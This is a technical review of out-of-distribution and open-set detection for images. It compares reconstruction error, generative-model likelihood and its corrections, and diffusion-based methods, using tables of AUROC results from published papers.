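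The same research group later replaced the variational autoencoder with an adversarial one, in which a discriminator pushes the codes towards the Gaussian clusters. *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* reports that reconstruction error alone, which had earlier been the worst detector, now worked much better than the classifier's confidence. Combining the error with the code worked best.

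The group attributes this to the adversarial model having a training phase devoted to reconstruction, while the variational model has to balance reconstruction against its other losses in a single phase. The test data may also have contributed, since the variational ablation used CIFAR-100 and the adversarial one appears to have used digits as knowns and letters as unknowns. On CIFAR-10, with animals known and vehicles unknown, the adversarial version had an F1 of 0.697 and the variational one 0.655. Its decoder turned one ship into something like a cat, and the method relies on such failures to reject unknown classes.

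Cao and colleagues do not use reconstruction error at test time. Their Gaussian-mixture variational autoencoder can give each class several clusters, because a class such as "vehicles" may contain both cars and trucks. One of their rejection rules divides the distance to the nearest cluster centre by the average distance to the other centres. If the distances are 1, 4 and 6, the ratio is 0.2 and the image is probably known. If they are 5, 5 and 6, the ratio is 0.91, which suggests that the image lies between clusters.

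They report F1 scores averaging 29.5% higher than CROSR's, with gains ranging from 3.9% on Fashion-MNIST to 61.3% on CIFAR-10. But their main comparisons change the rejection rule as well as the code, and they chose the thresholds using examples of unknown classes. For CIFAR-10, they also pretrained the encoder on the known classes and then froze it. Training the decoder afterwards could not have improved the code, so their largest gain is poor evidence that learning reconstruction and clustering together helps.

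### Learning features by filling in missing patches

Researchers can also use reconstruction to pretrain a network. In masked image modelling, they hide some patches of each image and train the network to predict them from the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* that this pretraining produces better features for detecting unknowns than classification does. A classifier can succeed by finding a few distinctive patterns for each class, and an unknown image may contain the same patterns. A network that fills in missing patches has to learn more about how whole images fit together.

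The MOOD method pretrains a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on the large ImageNet-21k collection. It then fine-tunes the network on ImageNet-21k's labels and again on the known classes. At test time, MOOD rejects an image if its features are far from those of the known classes in Mahalanobis distance, without reconstructing anything.

The table gives average AUROCs against outliers from other datasets.

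| Training | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-100 known | ImageNet-30 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked patches only | 0.745 | 0.622 | 0.511 |
| Masked patches, then known classes | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.929 |
| Masked patches, ImageNet-21k labels, then known classes | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| Pretraining by classification instead | 0.985 | 0.867 | 0.988 |

Masked reconstruction alone was close to chance on ImageNet-30, so the labels were essential. Adding it to training with labels helped a lot on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on ImageNet-30. On the fully trained network with CIFAR-100 as the known data, using the Mahalanobis distance instead of a softmax threshold as the score raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.970.

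*MOODv2* (2024) keeps the masked pretraining but replaces the Mahalanobis distance with ViM, a score that combines features with class scores. Part of ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the known data. This is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder on features, so the test itself uses a simple form of reconstruction. With masked pretraining, the differences between scoring methods became much smaller, which again suggests that good features matter more than the choice of score.

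Sun and Dong cite a finding by Azizmalayeri and Rohban that a vision transformer with a plain softmax score, and no reconstruction, outperformed other open-set methods.

Pretraining on a very large collection also makes it harder to say what counts as an unknown class. Li and colleagues emphasise that MOOD uses no examples of outliers, but ImageNet-21k has about 21,000 categories, including many of the animals, plants and foods that serve as unknowns in their tests. In one experiment, where a single ImageNet-30 class was known and the others unknown, they skipped the fine-tuning on ImageNet-21k labels to avoid training on the labels of the unknowns, and the AUROC was 0.920. In the other tests, the network may have learned to recognise some of the unknown classes during pretraining.

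## Can a generative model's likelihood tell known classes from unknown ones?

Some generative models calculate a likelihood, the probability density they assign to an input. Rejecting inputs with low likelihood requires no reconstruction, but it fails on ordinary images. Models trained on photographs of objects assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new photographs of the same kinds of objects.

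Likelihood, like pixel reconstruction error, depends heavily on how simple an image is. Some corrections tell certain datasets apart almost perfectly, but they help much less when the unknown images resemble the known ones.

### Why likelihood looked more principled

An autoencoder may reconstruct every image well, but a density model cannot give every image a high density, because its density over all possible images must add up to one. Raising the density of known images in training lowers it elsewhere, so unknown classes should get a low density even though the model was not trained on them.

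Bishop proposed rejecting inputs by their density in 1994, but for a long time nobody could learn a good density for anything as complicated as photographs. Newer models seemed to solve this. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same size by steps that can all be reversed. Its log-likelihood is exact:

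log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the density of the code, usually under a Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles all distances on a line, it spreads inputs near x over twice the length, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x).

### House numbers more likely than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea by training Glow on CIFAR-10 and measuring the likelihood it assigned to SVHN images of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

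The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical house number had a density about 2^3300 times that of the typical known image. A plain grey image had a higher density still, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A Glow trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for clothing. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

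PixelCNN and variational autoencoders failed on the same pairs. Averaging five Glow models did not help. Stopping training early would not help either, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes the same failure in Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces, most pronounced when the known images are more complex than the unknown ones.

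### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term explained the higher likelihood of house numbers, since that term was higher for house numbers while the density of their codes was slightly lower. They then trained a Glow whose volume term was the same for every image, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

This constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Suppose a model fits a Gaussian to known data with mean 0 and variance 4. Its log density at x is a constant minus x²/8, and x²/8 averages 4/8 = 0.5 over the known data. For unknown data with the same mean and a variance of 1, the average is only 0.125, so the unknown data have a higher average log-likelihood because they sit closer to the peak of the density.

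For images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the mean image, which they assumed was the same for both datasets. The average log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 is then about

(1 / 2σ²) · [α₁²(61.9 − 49.6) + α₂²(59.2 − 52.7) + α₃²(68.1 − 53.6)]

The numbers in brackets are the variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN in each colour channel, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian over codes, and the α's depend on the network's weights. Since squares are never negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as the formula also predicts.

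However, the formula compares each pixel's variance separately and ignores how pixels vary together. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, point out that a ball in the hole of a ring can have the same mean as the ring and a smaller variance in every direction, although the two shapes never overlap. They found that a neural network with only three hidden units could tell most CIFAR-10 and SVHN images apart.

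### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attribute the failure to image complexity, which they measure as the size of an image after lossless compression, L(x), also in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was −0.90 or stronger. Compressed size alone separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 about as badly as the likelihood did, with AUROCs of 0.077 and 0.083.

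Serrà and colleagues gave Glow images of random noise that they had made progressively simpler. They averaged the noise over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, then 4 × 4, and so on up to 32 × 32, which leaves a single colour, and enlarged each result to the original size. The likelihood rose at every step. Because only the block size changed, they infer that complexity matters. But averaging random noise over 2 × 2 blocks also divides its variance by four, so the experiment cannot separate their explanation from one based on variance.

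To separate the effects of compressibility and variance, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint noise to the house numbers, which makes the images harder to compress but hardly changes their variance. The pixel variance rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the likelihood of the house numbers fell below that of CIFAR-10. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the tiny rise suggests that this was its standard deviation, less than two brightness levels out of 255.) The result counts against variance as the cause in ordinary Glow models, though the formula strictly covers only the constant-volume version.

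Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher score means a more novel image. Suppose a known photograph needs 3.4 bits under the model and 4.6 under the compressor, while a simple unknown image needs 2.2 and 1.8. The unknown image looks more familiar by likelihood alone. The corrected scores are 3.4 − 4.6 = −1.2 for the known image and 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 for the unknown one, so the correction reverses the ranking. The compressor works as a general-purpose model of images, and a positive score means it encodes the image in fewer bits than the model trained on the known classes does.

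The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using a compressor called FLIF.

| Images tested as unknown | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
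| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction has no settings to tune, but its results depend on the compressor. For Glow trained on clothing images, the AUROC against digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

Lu and colleagues also tried a JPEG-based version of the correction on Glow. Within the CIFAR-10 test set, the corrected scores still ranked simple images as the most familiar, and their rank correlation with JPEG simplicity was 0.96. They conclude that a correction can improve detection without removing the underlying bias. But standard JPEG discards detail and produces small files, so subtracting their size may have removed less of the bias than subtracting the size of losslessly compressed files would.

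### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the compressor with a second generative model. They treat an input as a background plus a meaningful part, such as the black area around a shirt and the shirt itself. To learn only the background, the second model trains on copies of the known data in which random values replace some of the originals, typically 10% to 20%. This damages the shapes but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

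LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose the background of a shirt image contributes −50 to the log-likelihood and the shirt contributes −200, for a total of −250. A digit image has a larger empty background, which contributes −80, and its strokes contribute −40, so its total is higher, at −120. Now suppose the background model gives the same values for the backgrounds but −240 for the shirt and −42 for the strokes. Subtracting its log-likelihoods cancels the backgrounds and leaves log-likelihood ratios of 40 for the shirt and 2 for the digit, so the shirt now scores as more familiar.

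The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 with clothing as the known data and digits as the unknowns, and from 0.095 to 0.930 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknowns. Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on a different set of unknowns, such as the notMNIST letters. They also show that a developer can tune it on simulated unknowns instead.

### The entropy account

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why subtracting a second model helps. If images come from a distribution Q and the model is P, the average negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

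E[−log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits Q. The second, the entropy of Q, is the number of bits that even a perfect model of Q would need. A detector should use only the first part, because the second doesn't depend on the model, but the likelihood adds the two.

The figures from the complexity example can be split into entropy and divergence. The known images might have an entropy of 3.3 bits and a divergence of 0.1, for a total of 3.4. The unknown images might have an entropy of 1.7 and a divergence of 0.5, for a total of 2.2. The model's divergence is five times larger on the unknown images, but they still get the higher likelihood because their entropy is so much lower. A compressor's total contains the same entropy, so subtracting it from the model's total leaves the model's divergence minus the compressor's.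 This difference is 0.1 − 1.3 = −1.2 for the known images and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the unknown ones.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two parts, because entropy is hard to estimate for images. Their account is about averages over a dataset, but they show that the failure extends to most individual images if the gap between the averages is large enough. The ratio can still rank known and unknown images wrongly if the second model fits the unknown images much worse than the known ones.

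### Typical images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that low density is the wrong test for out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but sequences with about 60 heads are so much more numerous that we should expect one of those instead. An all-heads sequence would be evidence of a different coin. Similarly, samples from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 standard deviations from the mean, although the density is highest at the mean. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high density.

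Their test therefore rejects inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. For a batch of M images, it computes

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The test rejects the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which Nalisnick and colleagues set so that about 99% of batches of held-out known images pass.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. But if unknown images arrive singly among known ones, a developer cannot form a batch of unknowns. Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, which had an AUROC of 0.845 against SVHN but only 0.458 against celebrity faces. (They also list AUROCs of 0.140 and 0.420 for the typicality test itself. These match the shares of pairs that it rejected in the 2019 paper, so they are probably not AUROCs.)

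The test cannot work when known and unknown images have the same likelihoods. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of the CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula shows how this can happen. In the example, unknown images with an entropy of 2.4 and a divergence of 1 have a total of 3.4, the same as the known images.

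*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most of these fixes for reducing the model's evidence to one or a few numbers. Its method also tests batches, but keeps the separate likelihoods from each node of a probabilistic circuit, which is a network of simple distributions.

### Is the model, the training or the density at fault?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that even a perfect model could fail because of entropy. They report a related argument by Le Lan and Dinh that density depends on how a developer represents the data. Suppose the brightness x of an image is uniform between 0 and 1, so every brightness has a density of 1. If the developer stores x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 at a brightness of 0.1 and 1 at a brightness of 0.5. The same dark images now have a higher density than the brighter ones. A ratio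 of two densities avoids this problem, because changing the representation multiplies both by the same factor.

Others blame the models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that flows learn generic image features, and Zhang and colleagues, who consider poor fit the most likely cause. If the known and unknown images never overlap, a perfect model would give every unknown image a density of zero. Since real models give unknown images a density above zero, they must fit badly at least outside the known data.

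Just and Ghosal's results support the view that the type of model matters. A Gaussian fitted to the pixels, including the correlations between them, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0, as did two masked autoregressive flows, which use dense layers instead of Glow's convolutions. When the known images were clothing and the unknown ones were digits, the AUROC was 0.865 for the Gaussian, 0.918 for the smaller flow and 0.735 for the larger one. The larger flow was the worst detector of the three even though it had the highest likelihood on known images, which is the usual measure of a density model.

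Lu and colleagues asked whether generative models assign higher likelihood to simple images because of their training data. They retrained three models on the most complex tenth of CIFAR-10, and then on its single most complex image. After training on one image, iGPT, which predicts pixels in sequence, ranked the test images almost as it had after full training, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. An untrained iGPT did not rank the images this way, while an untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48. Models can therefore favor simple images without training on them, and Glow's architecture produces part of this effect before any training. Lu and colleagues consider the cause an open problem.

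The effect may also occur mainly with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data.

A newer fix relies less on the density model. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a memory bank of known examples and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. The perturbation increases the entropy of unfamiliar inputs, which lowers their likelihood. The flow still ranks known inputs above unfamiliar ones even when it receives only noise in place of the image. The information about novelty then presumably comes from the comparison with the memory bank, and the flow only converts the amount of noise into a score.

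### Unknowns that resemble the knowns

Most of these experiments are outlier-added tests. Even a simple model can do well on such a test. A Gaussian models only average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together, yet it gets a perfect score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

CIFAR-100 is a harder test, since its photographs look like CIFAR-10's. With a corrected likelihood, Glow's AUROC was 0.736 and PixelCNN++'s was 0.535. These figures overstate how well the models detect new classes, because Serrà and colleagues took their known scores from the training images. CIFAR-10's own test images, which contain no new classes, scored 0.618 and 0.514 the same way, so some of the apparent detection of CIFAR-100 is only detection of images outside the training set. Serrà and colleagues also warn that some CIFAR-100 classes overlap with CIFAR-10's, which makes the test unfairly hard. In published results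 they collected, a classifier trained with extra images as outliers reached 0.933. The typicality test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

Lu and colleagues found that PixelCNN++'s likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.90 with JPEG simplicity within the CIFAR-10 test set. This suggests that the AUROC in a class-split test on CIFAR-10 would depend on which classes the researchers held out. If they held out aeroplanes and ships, which have plain backgrounds, the raw likelihood would probably rank many of these images as more familiar than those of the known classes. The likelihood might seem to work if they held out frogs on cluttered ground instead.

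Ren and colleagues' experiment on bacteria comes closer to testing new classes alone. They trained on DNA fragments from ten classes discovered before 2011 and used 60 classes discovered after 2016 as unknowns. All the sequences were 250 bases long, so the known and unknown classes shared a format. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on GC-content (the share of bases that are G or C), a general property of the sequence much like an image's background.

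The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.634 for a classifier's highest softmax probability and 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. Ren and colleagues tuned the ratio on 60 other classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and without part of that tuning it scored 0.732. The ratio therefore helped with new classes too, but much less than it did with house numbers. Detection tended to be easier for bacteria genetically further from the known classes (a correlation of 0.57).

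## Do diffusion models make reconstruction error a better test of novelty?

Diffusion models avoid the autoencoder's bottleneck dilemma because the amount of noise added to a test image acts as the bottleneck, and a developer can change it after training. One trained model can therefore reconstruct an image through bottlenecks of many widths, and the resulting scores are much better than an autoencoder's at detecting images from other datasets.

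The evidence that diffusion models detect new classes is weaker. Much of the improvement on the best-known failure comes from measuring the error with a separate image classifier. Even a perfectly trained diffusion model can reconstruct some unknown images better than known ones.

### Noise as a bottleneck

A diffusion model trains on images mixed with random noise. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x₀ is

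x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises to 1,000. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. Removing the predicted noise step by step turns x_t back into a clean image.

When a_t is 0.99, the noisy image is 0.995 times the original plus 0.1 times the noise, so nearly every detail survives. When a_t is 0.01, the weights are swapped and only coarse features survive, such as the positions of large light and dark areas. The model must generate the rest from what it learned in training.

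Suppose a diffusion model trained on the digits 0 to 5 receives an unknown 7. If little noise is added, the strokes remain visible and the model returns the 7 almost intact. If a lot is added, the model may return a 1, which gives a large error, but it may also turn a known 3 into a 5.

Graham et al. found in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) that the best noise level depends on the datasets. They first reconstructed each image from a single noise level and measured the pixel error. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, raising the level from 250 to 500 increased the AUROC for detecting SVHN house numbers from 0.378 to 0.510. With the datasets swapped, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.748.

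### A hundred reconstructions of each image

Graham and colleagues therefore combine many noise levels instead of choosing one.

1. They add noise to the test image at 100 levels, evenly spaced from 10 to 1,000.
2. The model denoises each copy. A fast sampler takes one step for the faintest noise and 100 for the heaviest, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs of the network.
3. They compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways. One is the mean squared error over the pixels. The other is LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the features that an image classifier, AlexNet, computes for the two images.
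4. They standardise each of the 200 distances using held-out known images. If known images have an average distance of 0.20 at some level, with a standard deviation of 0.04, a distance of 0.30 becomes a score of 2.5.
5. They average the 200 standardised scores.

Without the fourth step, errors from the heaviest noise would dominate the average, because they are the largest even for known images. Replacing the average with a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture gave worse results.

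The tests covered 15 pairs of known and unknown datasets, including flipped copies of the known images. The baselines included autoencoders and several scores from Glow, a normalizing flow. The strongest baseline was Density-of-States, which checks whether the likelihood and its two parts fall in their usual range. The diffusion method did better on 13 of the 15 pairs. The table gives AUROCs for ten of them.

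| Known | Unknown | Autoencoder, pixel error | Density-of-States | Diffusion, pixel error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 0.750 | 0.981 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| Clothing | Upside-down clothing | 0.590 | 0.671 | 0.836 | 0.815 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.032 | 0.964 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.753 | 0.546 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
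| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.027 | 0.994 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Faces | Upside-down faces | 0.532 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| House numbers | Upside-down house numbers | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.582 |

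With CIFAR-10 as the known data, diffusion with pixel error still scored house numbers as more familiar than new CIFAR-10 images. LPIPS fixed this, but it relies on a separately trained classifier. With faces as the known data, diffusion raised the AUROC a great deal even with pixel error alone, so the noise levels helped too. Neither measure was reliable by itself, since LPIPS was at chance when the known data were CIFAR-10 and the unknowns were faces. The plain autoencoder did best on that pair.

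Turning an image upside down doesn't change its brightness, contrast or smoothness, so the AUROC of 0.933 for upside-down faces must come from the layout of the image. Mirrored faces scored only 0.503, presumably because a mirrored face looks like another ordinary face. But a detector that responds to layout will also reject known objects in unusual positions, such as an upside-down shirt.

Graham and colleagues also used six kinds of medical image, such as hand X-rays and head CT scans, treating one kind as known and the other five as unknown. Their lowest AUROC was 0.993. The plain autoencoder scored between 0.895 and 0.994 at the original image size, which suggests that the six kinds are easy to tell apart. The kinds differ in body part and often in scanner, so they differ in texture as well as class.

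### Faint noise still measures complexity

A diffusion model also estimates likelihood. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, add noise to an image and measure the network's error in predicting that noise. The average error over all noise levels estimates a bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a low average error implies a high likelihood.

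Faint noise is easier to spot against a plain background than against a busy one, so simple images have a low loss at faint noise levels even if they come from unknown classes. Other generative models have the same dependence on input complexity. Goodier and Campbell found that a diffusion model trained on clothing images had a lower loss on MNIST digits than on clothing at faint noise, and that this reversed at heavier noise.

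Their correction, the complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, is

CCLR = L_faint − L_all

where L_all is the average loss over all noise levels and L_faint is the average over levels below a threshold k. A low value suggests an unknown image. Suppose a shirt has a faint-noise loss of 0.30 and an overall loss of 0.16, while a digit has losses of 0.20 and 0.14. The digit looks more familiar by overall loss, but its CCLR is 0.06 against 0.14 for the shirt, so the ratio correctly marks it as more novel. L_faint plays the role of Ren and colleagues' background model without requiring a second network.

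With clothing as the known data and digits as the unknowns, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknowns, it rose only from 0.941 to 0.964. The 0.941 is odd, because Goodier and Campbell's own plot shows a higher average loss for CIFAR-10 than for house numbers at every noise level. Treating high loss as a sign of novelty should have given an AUROC below 0.5, so they may have reversed the score's direction for this pair. They tested only these two pairs, and their comparison with other methods uses the best k for each.

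Graham and colleagues standardise scores on known images, but this does not remove the effect of complexity. A simple unknown image gets scores below zero at low noise levels, which lower its average. When Graham and colleagues used only noise levels up to 200, their AUROC for clothing against digits fell from 0.974 to 0.697.

### Removing background and texture

LPIPS reduces the influence of small pixel differences by comparing features, but the features still describe backgrounds and textures. Lift, Map, Detect, a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, also changes what the model has to reconstruct. As Goodier and Campbell describe it, the method hides part of an image, has a diffusion model fill it in several times, and takes the median LPIPS distance between the filled-in versions and the original.

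A model trained on faces can infer a hidden mouth from the rest of the face, but when given a house number it has to complete an unfamiliar picture. Hiding a patch of plain wall would reveal little about whether the image is novel, since any model can fill it in.

Published results for this method vary. Goodier and Campbell list its AUROC as 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, while Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, list 0.821 for the same pair.

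Projection Regret, another 2023 method, aims to reduce the bias towards backgrounds. In principle, a detector can do this by subtracting an error that comes only from the background, much as a likelihood ratio does. Suppose an image lies 0.5 from its reconstruction, and 0.3 of that comes from grass, which the model always blurs. Reconstructing the reconstruction would blur the grass again but change the object little, because the first reconstruction already made it resemble the training images. If the second distance is 0.3, subtracting it from the first leaves 0.2 for the object. This works only if the background error is about the same both times.

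### Floods in satellite images

In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) used known and unknown images from similar sources. The SpaceNet 8 dataset pairs satellite images of the same places in Germany and Louisiana before and after floods. Le Bellier and Audebert trained a separate diffusion model for each region, using only images from before the flood.

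Their method, ODEED, uses no random noise. A diffusion model also defines a fixed path from each image to a noise-like code, and ODEED follows this path to an intermediate noise level t₀ and back, usually in 20 steps. With infinitely small steps, every image, known or unknown, would return unchanged, because the path is the same in both directions. The error therefore comes from the step size and grows where the path bends sharply, so ODEED can detect unknown images only if their paths are harder to follow accurately.

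The table gives AUROCs. The one-step method adds random noise and removes it in a single step. The nearest-neighbour method compares features from a network trained to label roads and buildings.

| Unknown images | Region of known images | Autoencoder, pixel error | One-step, LPIPS | ODEED, pixel error | ODEED, LPIPS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the flood | Germany | 0.284 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 | 0.519 |
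| After the flood | Louisiana | 0.263 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Visible flooding | Germany | 0.579 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 | 0.701 |
| Visible flooding | Louisiana | 0.685 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 | 0.543 |
| The other region | Germany | 0.849 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 | 0.936 |
| The other region | Louisiana | 0.283 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.809 |

ODEED detected floods better than the other methods, but the best error measure depended on the test. LPIPS worked best when the unknowns were all images taken after the flood, which differ in overall appearance. Pixel error worked best for visible flooding, which often covers only part of an image. The best t₀ also varied with the task and the error measure, so developers still had to tune the bottleneck, but they could now do it after training.

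The test for visible flooding comes closer to testing semantic novelty, since its known images include dry places photographed after the flood. Its labels are imperfect, because an image counts as flooded only if a flooded road or building appears in it.

In a simpler test, a diffusion model trained on cloud-free images detected clouds with an AUROC of 0.851. Using the average brightness of the image instead gave a higher AUROC of 0.883, although the diffusion model made fewer errors when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images.

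ODEED could not reliably tell one region from the other. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that the model generalises enough to reconstruct unfamiliar regions at low noise levels. A model trained on one region often detected floods in the other about as well as the model trained there. With LPIPS, a model trained on Germany scored 0.946 on images of Louisiana after the flood, against 0.945 for the model trained on Louisiana. This transfer is useful for finding floods anywhere, but not for recognising when images come from a new place.

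### A perfect model can prefer unknown images

Javid and colleagues show that better training would not necessarily solve the problem. They analyse an ideal denoiser, which makes the smallest possible average error on known images, and split the difference in error into two parts:

(average error on unknown images) − (average error on known images) = B + M

B measures how much harder unknown images are to denoise than known ones when each kind has a denoiser suited to it. M is the extra error on unknown images from using a denoiser suited to the known ones. M is never negative, but B is negative when the unknown images are easier to denoise.

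Suppose each image is a single number. Known images have mean 0 and variance 4, unknown images have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for known images multiplies the noisy number by 0.8 and has an average squared error of 0.80. The ideal denoiser for unknown images multiplies it by 0.5 and has an error of 0.50, so B is −0.30. Using the known-image denoiser on unknown images adds an M of 0.18, which brings their error to 0.68. The unknown images therefore have a smaller error than the known ones, even though the denoiser is ideal for the known ones.

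Unknown images can also lie between clusters of known ones. Suppose the known images are at −1 and 1 and the unknown ones are at 0. Heavy noise hides which cluster an image came from, so the denoiser predicts a value near 0. Its error is close to 1 for known images and 0 for unknown ones. When the noise is faint, the denoiser moves each image to the nearer cluster, so the error is larger for unknown images. Javid and colleagues prove this for two parallel sheets of known data with the unknown data midway between them.

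Their detector, DUO, combines the reconstruction error with a measure of the denoiser's sensitivity. In the example, a small nudge to a noisy image near 0 can move the prediction far towards either cluster, which shows that the denoiser is uncertain. DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the features inside the network change, and sums the three strongest components of the response. It sets the weights of the two scores using only known images.

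Broader training could make reconstruction error less useful, because M depends on how much the unknown images differ from the generator's training data. If a generator has trained on every kind of photograph, M will be close to 0 for a truck, even if the classifier's known classes include no trucks. That leaves only B, which measures how easy trucks are to denoise.

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, tested what happens when the generator and the known data do not match. They used one generator trained on CIFAR-10 for three sets of known images (CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces). Graham and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.550 with one type of diffusion model and 0.559 with another. With a generator trained on faces, the averages were 0.581 and 0.575. These figures do not contradict those of Graham and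 colleagues, who trained a model on each known dataset, but they suggest that a ready-made generator is a poor basis for reconstruction error.

### Using features instead of reconstructions

Rouzoumka and colleagues got much better results from the same generators without reconstructing anything. They add a little noise to an image, run the network once and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel in one or two of its layers. If z_j is one of these D numbers, and μ_j and v_j are its mean and variance over known images, the score for a layer is

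s = (1/D) Σⱼ (z_j − μ_j)² / v_j

Generators trained on CIFAR-10 gave an average AUROC between 0.886 and 0.919. In a separate comparison, a generator trained on ImageNet reached 0.962 and one trained on faces reached 0.935. Broader training therefore seems to help a detector that compares features with those of known images, although it may make reconstruction error a weaker test of novelty.

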